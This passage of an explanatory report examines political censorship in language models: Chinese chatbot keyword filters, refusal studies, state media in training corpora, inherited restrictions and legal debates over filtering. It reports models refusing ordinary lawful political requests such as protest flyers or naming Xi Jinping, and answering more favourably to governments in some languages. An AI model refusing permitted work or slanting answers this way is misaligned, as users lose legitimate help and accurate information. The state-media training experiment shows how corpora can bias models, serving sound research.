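| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The same law applies to all five companies, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao. This is possible partly because each company writes its own list. But Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model, not cases where the model itself had learned to decline a question or change the subject, so Doubao did not necessarily answer the other 226 queries frankly. The researchers also worked from outside mainland China, and users inside it may see different results. All the services have changed since.

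If the input filter of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query once, it did so in all five runs. Every blocked question contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, as one would expect from a keyword list. All four services blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in both simplified and traditional Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the massacre.

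Output filters were much less predictable. Of the 349 queries they blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in every run. An input filter checks the same question each time, but the model words its answer differently, and only some versions contain a term that the output filter rejects. A user who asks again may get an answer, which makes the block look like a technical fault.

### Blocking the leader's name

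One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's model correctly answered "Xi Jinping", and the server sent this answer to the browser, but the user instead saw a warning that the text "may contain inappropriate content". DeepSeek's output filter blocked the same question in at least four of the five runs in each language. Kimi's input filter blocked it in simplified Chinese but not in traditional Chinese.

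The answer was neither secret nor critical. Xi's name probably triggered the filters regardless of the rest of the sentence, much as the name "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT. A company has good reason to accept such errors, since failing to name Xi merely annoys a user, but insulting him could get the company into trouble with the regulator. The standard's limit on refusals may not cover this problem, because it concerns refusals by the model, and Qwen's model had answered.

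Some false positives have no obvious connection with politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao caused the refusal.

### Censorship or other causes

A Chinese model can also refuse a question, or get it wrong, for reasons other than the law. Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes by comparing four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

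Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Pan and Xu report in a supplement that refusals were most common for questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 protests, and rare for questions about historical events, national leaders and policies. The low refusal rate for leaders seems to conflict with the blocking of Xi's name. But Pan and Xu reached the models through programming interfaces, whereas Ablove and colleagues used the public chatbots, which may have extra filters.

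Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed all the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within that range. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the sensitive part. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A filter that removed Liu from the training text could cause such an error, but models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in that text.

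The first alternative explanation for the refusals is training data. Decades of censorship have removed many reports of protests from the Chinese web, and state media supply some of what remains. If training data alone explained the refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This comparison is not conclusive, because gaps in what a model learned from Chinese text could also affect its answers in English.

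Chinese developers might also have less computing power, or customers with different preferences. To test this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so general technical weakness or caution can't explain most of the gap on sensitive questions. This is their best evidence that companies restrict political answers on purpose.

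The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less than the later Chinese models. But it is only one model, and its developers' academic background may also have played a part. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

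### Tests of newer models

Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, and the fourth is a DeepSeek model from early 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in either of the other places. General caution about politics would not explain this difference, because it would affect all three versions equally.

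The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused some plain criticism. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, and found that the models could tell criticism from organising.

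The comparison between countries was less clear. Chinese models seemed stricter than American ones, especially on political requests, but with only eight models the difference could have been due to chance. It disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

Companies also differ. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The table shows how often the models wrote the posts without weakening the claim.

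| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more willing to write the critical posts than either American model in the table. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes its successor, GLM-5.3 Flash, answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Chinese origin is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model will write. Part of the restriction on Kimi came from a separate filter run by its developer, Moonshot, which rejected 55 of the 200 prompts about China.

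Counting refusals also misses answers that merely repeat the official position. A model that answered every question with the party line would have a refusal rate of zero. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, though what counts as balanced is partly a matter of judgement. In the other cases, they repeated Chinese doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

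Political filters seldom interfere with ordinary business use, but their errors can be strange. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about companies. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Kimi K2.6 refused no questions when the researchers reached it through an intermediary, but it refused 20 through Moonshot's own service, including six about the video game company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political.

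## Can censorship reach models that have no political blacklist?

China's rules for chatbots apply only to services open to the public in mainland China, but crawlers from any country can collect the text that Chinese censors leave online. Suppose a hundred people post about a protest, censors delete ninety of the posts, and two hundred newspapers publish the same official report. A week later, a crawler finds ten posts and two hundred copies of the report. A model trained on those pages learns the official wording as the usual way to describe the protest. Nothing in the data shows that ninety posts are missing, or that other people kept quiet out of fear.

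There is good evidence that state-controlled text has entered training data in this way and can change a model's answers. Some American models also refuse to write criticism of authoritarian governments, but the cause is much less certain.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015, with its domestic rival, Baidu Baike. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names. For sensitive pages, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error. Baidu Baike was also attractive as training text because it was 16 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia.

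The comparison used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Other researchers had trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For each political word, Yang and Roberts calculated:

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

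They did this first with words from Communist Party propaganda, such as synonyms of "stability" and "chaos", and then with a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Subject | Propaganda words | General praise and criticism |
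|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The results for dissidents contradict each other, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Deleting a subject from the training data may leave a model with no clear positive or negative associations for it, while propaganda creates positive associations for the subjects it promotes.

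Yang and Roberts then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The best type of program was 82.8 percent accurate with Baidu Baike and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no problem. But the programs made different mistakes, and those with Baidu Baike embeddings rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively. One of them gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Most of these differences were smaller in the most accurate type of program.

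The two encyclopedias also have different writers and readers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Yang and Roberts considered Chinese Wikipedia the closest thing available to an uncensored Baidu Baike.

### How much state media the corpora contain

Current models learn from web crawls rather than from one encyclopedia. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325.

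Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of such text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, as part of *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies published in Nature. They searched for documents that shared many five-word sequences with Chinese state media. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the comparison texts were state-scripted news and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

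The matches made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but as much as 24 percent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The second figure matters more for political answers, because a model learns little about the government from documents on unrelated subjects.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and counted how often it produced the second half. Two Claude models and three OpenAI models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese websites. The models had therefore probably trained on state-media text, though they may have learned some phrases from other sites that quoted them.

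In an update to the study, Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the test on newer models, which completed far more of the phrases. Larger models tend to memorise more text of every kind, so the increase does not necessarily mean that their training data contained a larger share of state media.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that they chose it because it had been trained on almost no Chinese state media. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about 50 percent if the training had had no effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after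 training on 64,000 articles it described China as a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

This experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause favourable answers, but it probably overstates the size of the effect in ordinary training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In a normal corpus, state-scripted articles are also mixed with a vast amount of other text.

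### Different answers in different languages

China's state media publishes mostly in Chinese, so if it influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in that language. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which model had written them. The raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons. In ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), for example, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

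The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries where most speakers of the main language live in the country itself. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the local language instead of English. Messing repeated this test too, with current models and 38 countries, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Such a correlation could have other causes, such as different conventions for writing about leaders.

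Ahmed and colleagues controlled for some of these differences by comparing simplified and traditional Chinese. People in mainland China write mostly in simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong use mostly traditional ones. A sentence can have the same grammar and meaning in both scripts, but the model receives different characters.

The researchers asked seven Western models about more than a thousand sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of dissidents, as well as 491 neutral nouns. They made each request ten times in simplified Chinese characters and ten times in traditional ones. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in simplified characters, but described surveillance, camps and genocide in traditional characters.

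To compare the answers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It was also 91 percent accurate at telling Chinese state media from the New York Times' Chinese edition. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, the classifier rated answers about sensitive subjects as closer to censored text when the question was in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Llama's answers also differed on neutral nouns, so censorship may not explain its result. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost none of the simplified-character answers as censored but a substantial share of the traditional ones.

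The refusals do not fit the theory neatly either. Overall, the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times) than in the simplified characters used in mainland China (7,850). Ahmed and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship. Their study therefore provides evidence of an effect on what some models write about China, but not of a general tendency to refuse more in simplified characters.

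Asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the differences in most models but did not remove them. People who left China and still prefer to read Chinese may therefore get the same official account from an American chatbot.

### Refusing to write protest flyers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) concerns refusals in English. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's decisions about what users may post. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six companies through APIs, with the cloud providers' content filters switched off. The requests came from Australia, so no restrictive law applied to the user.

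The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It asked the models for a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. An answer that dodged the task, such as a limerick without criticism, also counted as a refusal.

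The table shows refusal rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When it refused, it sometimes said that it would not criticise any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour.

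The Board also asked whether each government deserved support and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The models refused to answer 41 percent of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, often citing human rights, but also less likely to endorse protests against those governments, often citing the danger to protesters.

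The Board says it cannot determine the cause of these patterns. It nevertheless recommends that AI companies:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, and how the company responded
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction
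- look for restrictions that models have learned by accident, then report and correct them
- explain their safety measures to businesses and governments that build on their models.

When a separate filter blocks an answer, the operator can tell users why, because it can record which rule the filter applied. This is harder when the model has learned to refuse, since the company itself may not know the reason. But the company can still run paired requests like the Board's before releasing a model, and correct differences it cannot justify. These checks matter because a refusal stored in a model's parameters can affect users anywhere, whereas a social network can hide a post in just the country whose law forbids it.

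### Training data, caution or deliberate limits

State media in the training data is a good explanation for favourable answers in Chinese. The Llama experiment shows that training on state media can produce such answers, and the phrase tests suggest that commercial models were trained on it too. It is a weaker explanation for the Board's results, because a model that had learned a government's view of itself should recommend supporting that government, and in English the models did the opposite.

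Post-training probably explains much of the difference in refusals between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company and presumably learned from similar web text, yet Flash refused nothing and Pro refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive places. The companies may never have written a rule about Thailand's king. Training a model to avoid illegal activity in general could also have made it refuse requests that might break Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which it learned about from ordinary news reports. According to Osmonbekov, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned such laws in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, although this is only the model's own account.

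A model might also refuse out of caution about the user's safety. For example, the request mentioned a protest in Thailand but didn't say that the user was in Australia, and someone who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. Consistent with this, most models refused flyers more often than limericks. But a model could warn the user of the danger and still write the flyer. Caution also doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where people may criticise their leaders freely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. It may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of China's claim to the island.

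The evidence for deliberate limits is strongest for models from countries that require them, such as the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports something similar for Russia, where YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often in Russian. This suggests that their developers had a domestic audience in mind. However, some of those refusals were not deliberate limits, because the answer was only that the model had no information about the politician.

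Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the answers of American models. Outsiders know too little about the training to rule out undisclosed decisions by the companies. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the same problem in comparisons between regions, where training data, supported languages and moderation policies all differ at once.

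### Models built on Chinese ones

Limits deliberately trained into a model can also affect developers who never chose them. Suppose a company in Tokyo downloads a Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it on Japanese customer letters. The fine-tuning teaches the model to write polite replies but may leave its political refusals in place. The company has no Chinese keyword list and may never think to ask the model about Tiananmen Square.

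*R1dacted* (2025) finds such refusals in DeepSeek-R1 by putting the same question to R1 and to models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama. If they all refuse, the subject is probably one that the whole industry restricts, such as breaking into computer networks. If only R1 refuses, the paper calls this "local censorship". A developer could run the same comparison on any model before building on it.

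Developers can also pass on refusals through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that R1's political restrictions appear in several languages and carry over to models distilled from it. The restrictions must therefore be partly in R1's answers, not only in the filters around DeepSeek's own chatbot.

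Developers who notice an inherited refusal can often remove it by fine-tuning, but a slanted answer is easier to overlook. Messing found that, of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese, and that it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. A company that tests only for refusals would miss this slant and could pass the same phrases on to its own model.

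### Would a blacklist of state media help?

Ahmed and colleagues recommend cleaning censored content out of training data. The obvious method is to blacklist state media, and some developers already do this for Russia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, describes removing websites restricted by the EU or national regulators, including some identified by Latvia's media council. The developers also filter Russian-language text by topic. They argue that when a law punishes one side of a debate, as Russia's ban on "LGBT propaganda" does, the remaining text gives a false impression of agreement. But unless a topic filter makes exceptions, it also removes articles on the same subjects by Russian exiles, who cannot write about them at home.

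A blacklist of websites would miss much of the text it is meant to catch. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for the addresses of state media outlets and found that these sites supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues had matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX by comparing wording instead of addresses. The corpora and definitions differ, but part of the gap probably comes from ordinary websites that republish official news.

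In smaller languages, a blacklist would remove a lot of text. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5 percent of those pages came from outlets under government control, so blocking these outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur text in the corpus. For Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the loss would be nearly 6 percent.

Someone also has to decide which outlets belong on the list. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. It classifies Al Jazeera as state-controlled, and in 2025 it moved the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled. A blacklist based on that label would remove Radio Free Asia, which has long published news that China censors, so the developer would delete some of the same reporting as the Chinese government.

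Even a perfect blacklist of controlled outlets would not restore missing views. In FineWeb's English text, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent outlets opting out of crawling. By then, all state media made up 0.19 percent of English pages, so removing the controlled outlets would hardly change the size of the corpus. The independent outlets would still be absent.

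Adding the missing sources is therefore at least as important as removing propaganda, though mixing sources has limits. Li and colleagues let four models retrieve state media while answering questions about 251 disputed territories. When a model retrieved only one country's outlets, its answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. When it retrieved outlets from all the countries involved, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. That standard favours models that draw on Wikipedia, but the result still shows that combining several governments' propaganda does not produce a reliable account.

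A developer could instead add independent reporting, such as exile newspapers, or label state media so that the model learns whose view it is reading. Labels would keep the official position available to people who want to know it. But as Yang and Roberts point out, it is hard to tell afterwards which perspectives a corpus lacks, and no developer can add a post that censors deleted before anyone copied it.

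## When does filtering amount to censorship?

In the narrow sense, censorship is a government's suppression of speech. Many people also use the word for a company whose chatbot declines to write a protest flyer, or for a gap in a model's knowledge that nobody planned. The distinction matters to anyone who objects to a filter, because a court can strike down a government's order but can't repair a badly chosen word list. There are four cases:

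- The state orders the filter. China does this with its standard for chatbots, and so does the EU with its new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.
- Officials put pressure on a company, for instance by hinting at an investigation or the loss of a contract, and the company then adds the filter itself.
- A company filters for its own reasons, such as preventing harm or avoiding embarrassment.
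- Nobody intends the effect. Google's researchers wanted to keep obscenity out of C4, but their word list also removed a good deal of African American English.

Pressure is the hardest of these to prove. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But a company that expects pressure may filter before any official threatens it, which leaves no threat for a court to examine.

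The Oversight Board warns that models which spread one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", even if their developers did not intend it. A developer that learns of such an effect and leaves it in place is responsible for it, much as if it had chosen the filter.

### The test in human-rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. It therefore protects people who ask questions as well as people who publish. Under Article 19(3), a government may restrict this freedom only if it meets every one of these conditions:

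1. Legality: a law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids, and doesn't leave officials free to decide as they like.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
3. Necessity and proportionality: the restriction works, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and the harm to free expression is not out of proportion to the benefit.

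In 2011, the UN committee that monitors the treaty added that people may legitimately criticise heads of state and that governments may never use Article 19(3) to silence advocates of democracy.

The treaty binds only states that have ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. Since a company doesn't pass laws, legality for a company means having clear, public rules.

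One weakness of this adaptation is that companies have freedom of expression too, and nobody expects a newspaper to prove that rejecting an article was necessary. Critics can therefore hold a company to this test, but the company has no legal duty to meet it. It seems fair to apply the test more strictly to a company with many users and few competitors, because a refusal does more harm when few other chatbots would answer the question.

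### Weapons biology, personal names and political keywords

Removing weapons-related biology from pretraining has a legitimate aim, since an engineered pandemic would threaten public health and national security. It satisfies the legality requirement less well, because leading developers seldom disclose what they removed. A virologist who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the developer filtered out the subject or the model made a mistake.

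Whether the removal is necessary depends on the method the developer uses. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted fewer documents than the word list alone, worked about as well, and required little extra computation. Using the word list alone therefore fails the necessity test, because a milder measure was available.

The case for removing papers from the training data is stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer of a closed model can take the milder step of filtering the model's answers, with exceptions for approved biologists. Either way, less is lost than under a book ban, because anyone can still read the papers.

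Blocking a person's name also has the legitimate aim of protecting that person's reputation. But OpenAI published no rule about which names ChatGPT would block, and it did not explain most of the blocks. A milder filter could check only the answers that mention the person and stop those that accuse him of a crime without a real source. Such a filter takes longer to build, so a complete block may be reasonable for the first few days after a complaint. A permanent block is much harder to justify, especially for a law professor who takes part in public debate, or for people who share a blocked name.

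A library of political keywords usually fails the requirement of a legitimate aim. China's standard lists harm to the national image as a risk, but Article 19(3) does not recognise that as a reason to restrict speech. Preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim, so some of the keywords might pass. But the standard sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords, even if a company cannot find that many that prevent harm. Blocking the answer that Xi Jinping leads China, as some services did, serves no legitimate aim.

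A company can fail the same test without any government order. GitHub's blacklist for Copilot included "Palestine" and "liberal", and avoiding embarrassment is not a legitimate aim either. But a programmer could switch to another tool, whereas every chatbot legally open to the public in mainland China must follow the same political rules.

### Vague rules and lawful speech

Jacob Mchangama heads The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that applies human-rights standards to companies' rules. Its early 2024 report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, examined the policies of six chatbots. It found that the companies did not clearly define misinformation or describe the harm it might cause, and that their hate speech rules were not clear enough about which groups they protected. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that chatbots therefore often censor output on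 issues the companies consider controversial.

They also tested what the chatbots would write, using 268 prompts, according to the free-speech organisation FIRE. The prompts asked for what the researchers call "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial statements that may hurt members of a group but are not intended to harm them. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, according to the main result as quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that the chatbots were often willing to argue one side of an issue but not the other.

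The 40 percent figure is weak evidence about current models or ordinary questions. The researchers chose contentious prompts, and The Future of Free Speech's own later report, *That Violates My Policies* (2025), notes signs of greater openness by April 2025. That report also extends the comparison to eight AI companies and the laws of six jurisdictions.

The test also didn't show that vague rules caused the refusals, since a company with clear rules can still train a model badly. Anthropic's biology filter intervened far less often after the company made its rules more detailed, which is some evidence that vague rules contribute to refusals. Retraining the classifier on new examples may explain part of that improvement, though.

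FIRE objects to the timing of filters as well as their wording. It uses "preemptive safetyism" to mean treating some speech as inherently harmful and blocking it before anyone has created it. FIRE would rather have laws against using AI for fraud or harassment than bans on controversial subjects. Relying on legal action afterward works well for an insult or a false advertisement, because a court can punish the person responsible and compensate the victim, but punishment would come too late for instructions that could help someone start a pandemic.

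### Filtering as editorial choice

Other defenders of free speech emphasise the company's own rights. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the technology think tank TechFreedom, argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, decide how a model should behave and design its safeguards. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech against the government, would then protect those choices. The digital-rights group EFF similarly warns judges not to overlook the human choices behind a chatbot's words.

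Some selection is unavoidable. A developer who collects every available page still has to decide how to treat duplicates, spam and illegal images, and post-training consists of preferring some answers to others. An "unfiltered" model would only reflect whatever was common on the web.

This argument shows that filtering is not inherently censorship, but it doesn't justify any particular filter. It also does little for users, because editorial freedom protects editors from the state, while readers who dislike the result can only complain or go elsewhere. Newspaper readers at least know that someone selected the articles, but chatbot users may take an answer for a neutral summary of what is known.

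The main legal support for the argument is Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, including political ones. The companies' trade associations challenged the laws as a whole, and the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices merely to create a better balance of views.

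The cases are still going on. According to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, the Florida judge refused in June 2026 to decide for either side without a trial, but again found good arguments that the First Amendment protects moderation.

If the same reasoning applies to language models, a government can't easily force a developer to include or exclude lawful viewpoints. Choosing the sources for a corpus resembles editing an anthology, but an automated filter is a harder case. In a concurring opinion in Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a company relies on an AI tool to determine what is "hateful" and remove it. By that reasoning, a published word list might have a better claim to protection than a classifier, since a person approved every entry.

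### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Moody concerned posts written by people, and US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's own words are speech. In the leading case, a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had had intimate exchanges with its chatbot for months, took his own life. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question (Dobson Santiago, 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*).

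In another case, ChatGPT invented a story that the radio host Mark Walters was an embezzler. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the statement was not defamatory, that Walters had not shown the necessary fault, and that he could recover no damages. The court applied ordinary defamation law as if the answer were a publication, but it did not decide whether the First Amendment covers chatbots.

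Dobson Santiago argues that courts should consider the listener's rights instead of the machine's. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign "communist political propaganda" only to people who requested it. The foreign governments that sent the material may have had no rights of their own, but the American recipients had a right to receive it. A user could likewise have a right to receive a chatbot's answer even though the chatbot has no rights.

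Lamont is a useful precedent for filters because it struck down a state filter that people could opt out of. But the right it recognised limits only the government, so it wouldn't entitle users to an answer a company decided not to give.

Dobson Santiago also warns that companies could use this approach to attack every safety rule for a product that produces words. The proposed limit would protect the ideas in an answer but not the design of the system, such as the absence of an age check. Ideas and design are hard to separate in a chatbot. If a company designs one to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design fault is in what the chatbot tells him.

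Even if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, the law may still punish content outside that protection, including some false statements about people. But EFF warns that if courts gave chatbot output no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) adds that private litigants could sue to make developers remove ideas the litigants dislike.

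A developer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to filter more. A widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct. If she wins, developers might block only requests that show signs of planned violence, or they might block many ordinary questions about guns.

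### Two bans on fake nude pictures

Minnesota's ban on nudification took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids developers and website operators from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In practice, anyone who offers a general image generator in the state needs a filter.

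The Minnesota Attorney General's Office defends the state's ban on AI nudification in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). It cites an estimate that Grok, the AI tool from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. State lawmakers approved the ban by 197 votes to 1.

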